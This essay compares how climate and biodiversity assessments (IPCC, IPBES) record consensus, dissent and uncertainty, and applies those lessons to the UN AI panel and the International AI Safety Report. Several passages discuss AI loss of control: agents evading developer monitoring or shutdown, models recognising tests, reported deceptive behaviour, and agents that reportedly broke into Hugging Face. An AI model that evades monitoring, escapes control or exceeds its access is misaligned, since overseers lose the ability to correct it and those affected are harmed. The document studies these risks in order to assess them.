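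Publishing the comments and replies is a further safeguard, because authors are less likely to ignore an awkward objection if they know outsiders can read the exchange. But the record omits what the authors told each other, and it can be enormous. The IPCC received 78,007 comments on its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change. A researcher can search a record of that size for one objection, but it is too long for a minister to read.

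### How IPBES authors reached agreement

Discussions among the authors are harder to observe. Jasper Montana, a geographer, spent four months at the IPBES secretariat, sat in on meetings and interviewed 12 experts and five administrators. Montana (2016) reports in *Accommodating consensus and diversity in environmental knowledge production* that the Plenary followed UN tradition and treated consensus as the absence of formal objections. The expert groups had no strict rules for making decisions, and how they settled an argument depended on who was present.

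Montana calls the usual result "closure". People negotiated, came to see the outcome as a joint decision, and wrote it down, though they did not necessarily agree with it. They had a deadline and products to deliver, and a written text, table or diagram allowed them to move on.

One way to settle a disagreement was to list the competing views. More than 80 experts worked on the IPBES assessment of models and scenarios, and at one meeting a coordinating lead author complained that they all had different ideas of what a model was. The author wanted the assessment's leaders to impose a definition, even if nobody liked it. A colleague suggested a typology that would include every kind of model instead.

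Listing different views in a typology works well when people use a word differently or prefer different methods, as with a list of five kinds of model. It works much less well for disagreements about facts, because listing two incompatible answers to the same question only restates the problem. Montana adds that a view gets into a typology only if someone is there to argue for it. A later review of research on IPBES, *Participation and inclusiveness in the Intergovernmental Science–Policy Platform*, similarly concludes that aiming for consensus limits the diversity that IPBES also wants. Montana's evidence comes from 17 interviews and a handful of meetings in one organisation's early years, but the mechanism does not seem specific to biodiversity.

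### Does consensus hide the worst cases?

The best-known argument against seeking consensus comes from climate science. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out the part the IPCC understood least, any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time could not represent it well. The top of the previous range, published in 2001, had been 88 centimetres, so a reader who missed the omission could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

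Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) used this case in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that agreement had been valuable while governments still needed convincing that people were changing the climate, but that once governments accepted this, they needed to know the full range of possible outcomes, including those the models missed. They wanted assessors to give more weight to other evidence, such as past climates and the judgements of individual experts.

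Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) generalised this in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* They collected cases in which scientists had predicted less change than later occurred, including the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They found fewer cases of over-prediction, and argued that this was because scientists value restraint. Researchers look unprofessional if they raise a false alarm but merely careful if they underestimate a danger, so a group looking for wording that everyone accepts will drift towards the milder version.

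There are good replies. In 2008 Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report on the physical science, and several of its authors answered Oppenheimer that the IPCC had not hidden the omission, since it had warned in its summary that it could not exclude larger rises. This is true, although many people quoted the range without the warning. Errors in the other direction are also easy to find. The IPCC acknowledged in 2013 that 111 of 114 model simulations had shown more surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than occurred. Fifteen years is a short period for judging a climate model, but some of the evidence for under-prediction also covers short periods.

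Biodiversity assessment also shows that consensus does not always remove dramatic findings. Hundreds of authors and more than a hundred governments accepted the 2019 IPBES global assessment's famous finding that around a million species face extinction. The estimate applies the threatened share of well-studied groups, about 25%, to most other non-insect species and a tentative 10% to insects, which make up most of all species.

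The evidence supports the claim that authors who want agreement tend to leave out whatever they cannot agree how to measure, which is narrower than the claim Brysse and colleagues made. These omissions lowered the estimate for ice sheets, but they could raise it in another field, for example if the authors could count harms but not the ways people adapt to them.

The IPCC has since found a way to report both the consensus and the worst case. For a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for their individual judgements. A sea-level rise of more than two metres by 2100 fell within the 90% range of the combined answers for high emissions. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a likely range that reached about one metre for very high emissions, but said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. A port engineer can plan for the first figure and check whether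 the port would survive the second.

### The case against printing every dissent

Consensus can hide a serious minority view, but an assessor who prints every objection will include bad ones, which readers are poor at discounting. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming from leading American newspapers. In about 53% of them, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes alone explain it, although scientists were far less divided.

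Readers can misjudge how far experts agree even when they are told how many hold each view. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people the number of economists on each side of various questions. Participants who also saw a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the questions on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were split. This is a problem for printing minority statements, because a well-written one may influence readers more than a count of 38 to two.

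Companies can also exploit a right to dissent. Tobacco companies spent decades funding efforts to cast doubt on whether smoking causes cancer, and a sympathetic scientist with a guaranteed dissenting footnote would have been very useful to them. An AI company with an employee on the panel could use such footnotes to cast doubt on AI risks.

Still, these are reasons to set conditions on dissent rather than to forbid it. A minority view is more likely to turn out to be right about AI than about smoking. Researchers have agreed for decades that smoking kills, but they have no comparable agreement on how AI agents will behave in three years.

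### The UN Panel's "broad consensus"

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but they do not say how broad the "broad consensus" behind their preliminary report is. They affirm only their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). A finding might have the support of 39 members or of 25, and readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted.

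A week after the panel published its report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report smooths over differences one would expect among forty people from many disciplines and regions. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its rules for minority positions, and summaries of its meetings. Dignum did not oppose the panel's existence, having sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

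The critics are right about the threshold, but they slightly overstate their case when they quote the panel as admitting that "no member endorses every point". The members wrote only that nobody is *expected* to endorse every point, which could be true even if all forty agreed on everything. The disclaimer therefore gives readers even less information than the critics thought.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve the reports, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed, with notes of dissenting opinions. Two-thirds majorities are familiar at the UN, and a single country could not block the text. A vote would also produce a number, but it would reduce each person's view to yes or no. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance and someone who thinks it has a 45% chance would both vote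 for "unlikely".

### A named dissent in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has an explicit rule on dissent. Under procedures the UK government published in 2024, authors should report where and why experts disagree. The chair makes the final decision, but members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The procedures covered only the first report, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still described this option in July 2025, while the team was preparing the second.

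One member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, has recorded dissent. His two entries appear under the heading "Differing views" at the end of the interim version of May 2024, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did, and that this could undermine the report's influence. He also asked later editions to cover AI's effects on information, education and democracy, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

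Neither entry disputes a finding. Seoighe objected to tone and scope, which are largely questions of values, and readers can't tell from that page which facts the experts contested. The objections had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues covered manipulation in the 2026 edition and acknowledged AI's benefits at the start, but left human rights to other bodies. That edition has no section on differing views.

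The rule gives a right of dissent to the governments' nominees, many of whom are officials, but oddly not to the writers or senior advisers, who know the technical literature best. A specialist who thinks the chapter on AI agents is wrong can argue with the chair or leave. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual. This protects the specialists' reputations, but readers still don't learn what they think.

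The writers describe disagreement in the text itself. One of them, Sayash Kapoor, defended this practice in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. He called the experts' opinions "wildly different" and said that even laying out where they disagree is helpful, because those areas often need more work.

### Three descriptions of one dispute

Loss of control is a good test of that practice because experts disagree about it more than about almost any other AI risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the passage on loss of control from the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The table compares that passage with the 2026 edition's and the UN Panel's.

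| | Safety Report, January 2025 | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's systems | "Broad consensus" that they lack the necessary capabilities | Early signs of the capabilities, but not at the level needed | Current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk |
| Expert opinion | Some find it implausible, some likely, some a modest but very serious risk | Some find it implausible, others likely enough to merit attention | No disagreement mentioned |
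| Period | The next several years | None given | None given |

The 2026 edition is much more detailed than the UN Panel's single paragraph. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They cite six works for the view that outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. This is close to what IPBES requires of its authors, though the number of citations does not show how many researchers hold each view.

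The 2025 edition described three groups of experts, one of which thought loss of control likely within several years. The 2026 summary of expert opinion merges that group with people who see a modest risk, and it drops the time period. The phrase "likely enough to merit attention" combines a factual claim with a value judgment, so a person who puts the chance at 1% and a person who puts it at 60% could both accept it. The writers may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but readers can no longer see the most alarming estimate as a separate view, which is the effect Oppenheimer and Brysse warned about.

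The UN Panel's paragraph errs in the other direction. Its members write that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency, but they don't mention that some experts consider severe scenarios implausible. The panel wrote quickly and had many subjects to cover, but it could have noted this disagreement in one clause. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so the difference probably comes more from the space and time available than from his views.

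Some of the apparent disagreement may come from different definitions of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The UN Panel writes of losing control of "one or more AI agents", which could include an agent that escapes from a test and is brought back under control within days. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer a common, workable definition, although California already includes loss of control among the incidents that developers should report.

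Governments have to act on these descriptions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart concentrates on other risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The same paper finds "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios but still considers them worth sustained study. An official deciding on a budget needs to know how many experts take the risk more seriously than this, and why.

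### A design for structured dissent

The UN Panel could find out by asking its own members. Conservation scientists already have a suitable method, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, see the group's anonymous answers, discuss them, and make a second private estimate. The design below adapts this method to one claim about AI and adds rules for dissent.

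The members first agree on a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, such as "Before the end of 2028, an AI agent will keep running for 30 days on computers that its developer does not control, without any person's help and despite the developer's efforts to stop it." The claim "AI might escape human control" is too vague. Two members who expect opposite answers should draft the claim together, so that neither side can later complain about the wording. The 2028 example does not cover the slower kind of loss of control, in which people gradually hand over their decisions to AI, which would need a separate claim.

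Each member then sends a probability and a short reason to someone outside the panel, who removes the names. This has to happen before any discussion. Otherwise members will hear a co-chair's opinion first, and some will adjust theirs to match. Members who know little about the subject can decline to answer. After the discussion, everyone answers again, and the panel publishes the second set of answers. Suppose they look like this (the numbers are invented):

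| Probability | Members |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | 14 |
| 2% to under 10% | 12 |
| 10% to under 30% | 7 |
| 30% to 50% | 0 |
| Over 50% | 3 |
| No answer | 4 |

Of the 36 panel members who answered, ten put the chance of the event at one in ten or higher, which most governments would consider far too high for an event of this kind. Only three think the event more likely than not, so nobody can present their view as the panel's. The table shows both facts. An average would hide them, and one member could shift it by giving an extreme answer. A drafter looking for consensus would write that the panel considers the event unlikely, which the other 33 members could accept, but that wording would leave out the ten higher estimates.

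Next, each camp writes down what evidence would change its mind. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Members at the low end might agree to raise their estimate if an agent passed such checks and paid for its own servers in a realistic test. Members at the high end might argue that tests are unreliable because models recognise them. They could agree to lower their estimate if outside evaluators secretly planted misbehaving agents inside several companies for a year and the companies' monitoring caught nearly all of them. Both tests are feasible, and funders would learn which experiments matter most. If a camp could name no such evidence, that would also help readers judge its position.

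The minority may then publish a statement of no more than 150 words, signed by at least three members with their names and employers. The statement must cite evidence, and a review editor from outside the panel checks that the sources support the claims drawn from them, without judging the conclusion. It appears directly below the table, so that readers see how few people signed before they read the argument. Koehler's experiment suggests that this will not fully prevent false balance, so the word limit should be strict. A lone dissenter could still publish an objection in an online annex, where researchers can find it if it turns out to be right.

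One weakness of this design is that the table would show only what forty panel members think, and they are not a sample of the field. Anonymity lets members be honest but also careless, since nobody has to defend a number. The design also cannot handle disputes about values, because a member who thinks the whole question distracts from harms that AI is already causing may give the same 1% as a member who wants to spend billions on it. The first member's objection needs a different outlet, such as a short published explanation of how the panel chose its priorities, which Tucker and colleagues also requested.

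Each claim would take perhaps a day of each member's time, so the panel could manage about five a year. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and loss of control would be an obvious topic to start with. Jobs would be another, since members could estimate how much employment in a named occupation will fall by a given date. For most other findings, one sentence on who disagrees and why would be enough.

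## Expressing confidence and likelihood

A panel member who puts the chance of losing control of an AI agent at 5% might be reporting a careful calculation or a hunch. Readers need to know which, so assessors report confidence as well as likelihood. Likelihood is the probability that a stated outcome will occur. Confidence is how well a finding is supported, judged from the evidence and the agreement among sources.

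Likelihood can be high when confidence is low, and vice versa. A ticket in a lottery with ten million numbers has a one in ten million chance of winning, and anyone who has read the rules can have very high confidence in that figure. An ecologist who visits a pond once, finds few frogs and sees builders at work next door may think it 90% likely that the frogs will be gone in five years, but confidence in that estimate is low because a second visit could cut it to 40%.

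Governments can ignore a risk if assessors are highly confident that it is small. If a risk looks small only because nobody has studied it, governments should probably fund some research before ignoring it.

### The IPBES four-box model

IPBES authors must attach a confidence term to every key finding in a chapter's executive summary and in the summary for policymakers. They choose the term by judging first the quantity and quality of the evidence, and then the level of agreement across the data, the literature and experts, not just within the author team.

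| | Little or weak evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

A "well established" finding needs a comprehensive synthesis, such as a meta-analysis, or several independent studies that agree. "Established but incomplete" means that studies generally agree but are few or address the question imprecisely. A finding is "unresolved" when several independent studies reach different conclusions. "Inconclusive" is for findings with little or no evidence. The guide for authors associates this last term with speculation, while the IPBES glossary refers to "major knowledge gaps".

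The pollinator assessment found that wild bees on farmland are much scarcer and less varied farther from field margins and remaining natural habitat, even over a few hundred metres, and labelled this "well established". It labelled the finding that losing pollinators harms the reproduction of wild plants "established but incomplete". A farm ministry could base a rule about hedgerows on the first finding. The second is solid enough to worry about, but a research funder might want to look at it before a regulator does.

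Each label needs a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how the authors judged the evidence. IPBES advises authors to write down their own ratings before discussing them, as experts do under the IDEA protocol. It also asks them to explain low confidence, which may come from vague words, an inherently unpredictable system, poor data or methods, or different views of the world. More data would help if the data are poor but would not clarify a vague definition. AI assessors would need to add a fifth cause, evidence that a company keeps private, because the remedy is access to that evidence.

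IPBES tells authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where they can, by rewording findings in terms of what is known. This advice is doubtful because, although it makes a summary clearer, it can lead authors to leave out the findings that most need a warning. The IPCC, which grades confidence on five levels from very low to very high, has a similar gap. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses IPCC statements as a dataset, reports that IPCC authors leave most "very low confidence" statements out of their final reports. In AI, some of the least-studied risks could also be the most serious, so leaving them out of an assessment would be a serious omission.

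### The likelihood scale

IPBES adapted its likelihood terms from the IPCC.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors start in the middle of the scale and move towards either end only as far as the evidence supports.

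IPBES sets conditions for using likelihood terms. The outcome must be well defined, and authors must combine their own judgement with statistical analyses of observations or with model results. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If they can make a good estimate, they should give a range such as 90–95% instead of a term. They should consider giving both the chance that an outcome will happen and the chance that it won't, since people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. They should not drop a rare but very serious outcome to reach consensus.

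IPBES suggests adding likelihood terms to findings that are already "well established". This avoids a problem with the IPCC's reports that James Risbey and Milind Kandlikar examined in 2007. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review, describes the problem as low confidence paired with a very high or very low likelihood, which may confuse readers. It is hard to know how to use a finding rated "very unlikely (low confidence)". But an AI assessor who followed the IPBES practice would give no likelihood for most of the risks that governments ask about.

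The two IPBES scales also overlap more than they should. "Virtually certain" is both the highest grade of "well established" and a likelihood above 99%, and the guide calls the likelihood scale a "quantitative" assessment of confidence. A new body could easily avoid this by using different words for each scale. It would also need more terms at the bottom of the likelihood scale, because a one in 200 chance of a catastrophe and a one in a million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely" but call for very different policies.

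### How readers understand the words

A defined scale helps only if readers use the definitions, and mostly they don't. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, they estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values the sentence could mean.

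The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the words, and the second could open the IPCC's table of definitions whenever they liked. The third saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term in the sentence. The fourth saw narrower ranges, such as a band of five percentage points for "very likely".

Having the table available made little difference. Excluding "more likely than not", which was missing from the IPCC's table, only 6% of the ranges given by the first group and 14% of those given by the second fell entirely within the official ones. A quarter of the readers who saw no numbers in the text put "very likely" below 70%, although it means more than 90%.

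Readers interpreted likelihood terms more accurately when the sentence included their numerical ranges. The share of best estimates that fell outside the official range dropped from 53% to 41%. Without the ranges, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and adding them lowered it to 24% and 17%, respectively. But 17% is still too high for "very unlikely", which means less than 10%, even though that definition was printed next to the term.

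Part of the trouble at the low end may come from how the sentences were worded. Budescu and colleagues rewrote some IPCC statements to get enough examples, and three of the rewritten statements had double negatives. One said it is "very unlikely" that heat waves will *not* become more frequent. Many people would find that confusing whatever number appeared beside it.

The main result has held up well, though. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most of them took "very likely" to mean about 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that putting numbers beside the words raised the share of correct readings from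 27% to only 40%.

Budescu also proposed changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. Thresholds based on American readers' everyday usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's thresholds. This change would be awkward for the IPCC because "very likely" would then mean one thing in old reports and another in new ones. The AI bodies have no existing scale, so they could start with better thresholds and ranges that do not overlap.

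These misreadings could lead people to overestimate AI risks, whereas the concern with climate reports is that people underestimate the likelihood of things scientists consider nearly certain. Many of the worst outcomes discussed in AI have low estimated probabilities, and a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in three will be far more alarmed than the estimate warrants. AI assessors should therefore give the numerical probability every time they use such a term.

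### Confidence wording in the AI assessments

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not define a confidence or likelihood scale for its preliminary report. It used ordinary words like "may", "can" and "likely", and the strength of a claim sometimes changes within the report. In the executive summary, AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific papers by roughly 60% in some settings, but later in the report it "can cut" that work by the same amount. According to the summary, automated laboratories also increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold, while the later passage reports more than ten times as much data. A laboratory can collect ten times the data without discovering materials ten times as fast. These slips are small, but checking each summary finding against a traceable account would probably have caught both.

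The panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet reach confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, biological misuse, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. The list is useful because it effectively labels whole subjects as low-confidence. But it appears on page 45, while the figure for young American workers is on page 18 with no such warning beside it. The list also omits loss of control, although the panel offers the seven areas only as examples.

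Bengio and colleagues explain their evidence better in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. They distinguish risks with robust real-world evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from models, laboratory studies and theory. They also list evidence gaps in each section, but they use "likely" more loosely. In the opening pages, they apply it to a judgement about the present (adoption rates in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remain below 10%), a forecast (AI will "likely" automate many cognitive tasks) and something practically certain (risk management will "likely" fail to prevent some incidents). They give no probability for any of the three.

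The most prominent statement that gives no probability is Bengio's remark in July, reported by Xinhua, that science "cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is true whether the chance of such harm is 60% or one in a billion. Scientists also cannot guarantee that a new vaccine or bridge will never cause a disaster.

On a more generous reading, Bengio may have meant that nobody has shown a catastrophic failure of advanced AI to be extremely improbable, as aircraft makers must do before anyone may fly in a new model. He did point to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. If that is what he meant, he could have said that no developer has shown the risk to be below some stated level. That claim would be more informative, and a developer could try to refute it.

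In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated uncertainty about it as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This avoids two common mistakes, but an official still can't tell whether the panel thinks the probability of such a loss is 1% or 30%.

### Three claims and their labels

The four-box model would work for the UN Panel's findings without much change. The table applies it to three findings, each stated first as a busy reader might repeat it and then in a more limited form.

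| Claim | Label | More limited claim | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The length of software tasks that AI can do doubles every four to seven months | Established but incomplete | AI agents can do much longer software tasks than they could two years ago | Well established |
| AI is reducing employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Unresolved | Young American workers in exposed jobs have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15% | Established but incomplete |
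| AI makes a deliberately caused pandemic more likely | Inconclusive | AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon | Established but incomplete |

The first claim comes from METR, the non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR times human experts on software and research tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI agent can complete about half the time. In the chart reproduced by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, this length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards. The trend is clear, and growth in an index that combines about 40 other benchmarks also sped up in 2024. But the doubling time comes from one organisation's tasks, and the panel rightly attributes it to "one study" of "certain software tasks". Most software jobs are also messier than a test, so the evidence fits IPBES's description of studies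 that address the question imprecisely.

The claim would be "well established" without the rate, because several independent tests show that agents have improved enormously. On CyberGym, where agents must reproduce known security flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel also stated that agents will "soon" complete tasks lasting days or weeks if the trend continues. This is a forecast, so it needed a likelihood as well as a confidence label. It was a good forecast, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but a reader in July could not tell how sure the panel was.

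For employment, "unresolved" fits because the American and Danish data are good but conflict. The claim limited to the United States avoids that conflict, and Bengio and colleagues also report signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. That claim is still incomplete, because a fall in employment does not prove that AI caused it. Higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom could have reduced employment among the same young people.

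The panel's inference from this contrast, that institutions change AI's effects, deserves "inconclusive". Two countries are too few to support it.

The claim about biological weapons is the hardest to label because it combines two claims with very different support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions for a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. The first claim is at best "established but incomplete", since a model that answers a laboratory question well may still not help a novice complete weeks of practical work. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. That was a sensible precaution, but like "cannot guarantee", it doesn't show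 how likely the harm is.

The second half of the claim is "inconclusive", because a would-be attacker also has to obtain materials, produce an agent that survives, and spread it. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold such people back. An even narrower claim, that AI systems can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, is close to "well established".

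Another assessor might reasonably move one or two of these labels by one box. For example, someone who thinks the Danish and American studies answer different questions could call the broad employment claim "established but incomplete". A traceable account would show where that person disagreed, so readers could decide for themselves which label fits.

The label "inconclusive" describes the state of the evidence on AI and pandemics. It doesn't indicate how large the risk is, so officials should not read it as "unlikely". An assessor who applies the label to a potentially catastrophic outcome should explain this in the same paragraph, because a government looking for a reason to do nothing could easily misuse the word.

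### Events that have never happened

A common objection to giving a probability for an AI catastrophe is that unprecedented events have no frequencies. A weather forecaster can count how often it rained on days like today, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The IPBES conditions for using the likelihood scale call for observations or model results, so an assessor following them should not use the scale here.

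Risk scientists usually answer that a probability can measure a person's degree of belief. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends such subjective probabilities where uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and suggests giving them as ranges. An assessor might put the chance that a model produces inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, meaning they consider it at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one. The assessor also reports the "strength of knowledge" behind the range, so that officials can decide whether to act or to collect more data first. This resembles the IPBES pairing of confidence with likelihood, except that assessors can give a number even when the evidence is weak.

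Sceptics are right that anybody can make up a range, and that a "5%" given on its own can look more scientific than it is. But officials who read "may" or "cannot guarantee" will supply their own numbers, and the experiments on IPCC terms suggest that these will vary widely. A government that spends nothing on a risk is also acting as though the probability were low, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

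Unprecedented events often have parts that have happened before. In the September press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: the agent's goal is not the one its developers intended, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three were present last summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Assessors could ask companies how often each condition occurs in tests and in ordinary use. They could not estimate how often all three occur together just by multiplying the rates, because a more capable agent may also be better at finding surroundings that let it act. The rates also would not show whether people could regain control afterwards, but they would give forecasters much more evidence.

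The objection is strongest for outcomes that nobody has defined. Two people who give "AI undermines human autonomy" a 20% chance may be picturing different events, so their matching numbers don't show that they agree. Assessors should define the event more precisely or describe it without a number.

### Elicitation, ranges, scenarios and conditional statements

Assessors can describe an uncertain future in several ways, and the UN Panel used most of them in its few pages on the economy. One was a range of forecasts, from conservative ones in which AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years to others in which it raises economic output by 5–7% over the same period. A range stops readers from fixing on one number. But these two figures measure different things, and the panel does not say which it finds more believable, so readers can quote whichever they prefer.

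Structured elicitation, such as the IDEA protocol, combines many experts' estimates into one. The panel cites a large exercise of this kind, in which economists' median estimate of American productivity growth by 2030 was about 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was between experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress but expected different economic results. This pattern, which an assessor could not learn from a range, suggests that better forecasts of AI capabilities would not settle the argument about growth.

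However, elicitation results depend heavily on the exact question. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the 1.2% as AI's own contribution to productivity in its main text, but as productivity growth in a footnote, which would include every other cause as well. The difference would matter to a finance ministry using the figure.

Scenarios suit questions for which experts cannot give useful probabilities. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. An education ministry could check whether its plans for training programmers would work in each one. But the scenarios have no probabilities attached, so readers may assume that all four are equally likely or choose the one they like. Nobody can score a set of scenarios afterwards, because one of them will usually be roughly right.

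A conditional statement, such as the panel's forecast about tasks lasting days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues", makes its assumption explicit, but people tend to drop the "if" when they repeat the statement. IPBES asks authors to judge a conditional finding separately from the findings it depends on, and an AI assessor should do the same. Readers would then get one judgement on whether the trend will continue and another on what follows if it does.

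A big advantage of elicited forecasts is that people can check them later. The usual measure for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

By this measure, some expert forecasts about AI have been poor. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Several AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so the two groups' Brier scores on the question were about 0.95 and 0.84. A single question is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a larger set of forecasts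 shows a similar pattern. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that forecasters with strong general records had missed by the most, AI experts had missed by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself, who had expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

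This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in AI capabilities, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of harm, because harm also depends on how people use AI and how well they defend themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between how accurate people were on its short-term questions and how worried they were about catastrophe in the long run. So a panel could reasonably give more weight to members with good records when it forecasts next year's capabilities, but those records give it no basis for ranking members' views on extinction.

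For loss of control, the UN Panel should probably combine elicitation with a confidence label and a stated condition. It could replace "cannot guarantee" with a statement like this one, which uses the invented votes from the earlier example of structured dissent: "We asked members how likely it is that, by the end of 2028, an AI agent will have run outside its developer's control for 30 days, if companies keep giving agents more freedom at the present rate. Of the 36 who answered, 26 put the chance below 10% and three put it above 50%. The evidence is inconclusive, mainly because companies do not publish how often their agents evade monitoring." This is longer than Bengio's sentence and would make a worse headline, but a minister could use it to decide how much to spend and what to ask the companies for.

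## Policy relevance and the role of governments

An official who has read a finding and its confidence label still has to decide what to do about it, and will be tempted to ask the assessors. IPBES limits how far its assessors can answer. Its *Procedures for the preparation of Platform deliverables* requires a summary for policymakers to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and the UN Panel works under the same rule. Four sentences about chatbots illustrate the distinction. The finding comes from the panel's preliminary report, and the other three are invented.

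| Kind of sentence | Example | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Studies of people who used chatbots for mental health recorded harmful responses in 9% of interactions. | Yes |
| Conditional | If a government wants children to keep their AI tutors, a ban on all chatbots for children will defeat that aim. | Yes |
| Comparison of options | A ban would spare children the harmful responses but take away their AI tutors. Restricting certain features would keep the tutors but let some harmful responses through. | Yes |
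| Recommendation | Governments should restrict high-risk chatbot features for children. | No |

The test is whether a government could accept all the evidence and still reject the sentence because it wants something different. A government that values safety far more than tutoring could reject the recommendation and order a ban without disputing any of the studies, but it would have no reason to reject the other three sentences.

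A conditional statement can still imply a recommendation if nobody could reject its aim. For example, "If governments want to protect children, they must restrict high-risk features" implies a recommendation because "must" rules out a ban, which would also protect children. A comparison can also imply a recommendation if it leaves out an option or gives the drawbacks of only some options. Assessors can check for this by asking whether supporters of each option would recognise their own case in the sentence.

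The boldest message of IPBES's 2019 global assessment was that goals for 2030 and beyond may be achievable only through "transformative changes" in economies, societies, politics and technology. Governments had set many of those goals themselves, and because the message was conditional, a government willing to miss them could accept it without endorsing the changes. AI assessors have fewer agreed goals to start from, so they will more often have to set out several possible aims and say what each would require.

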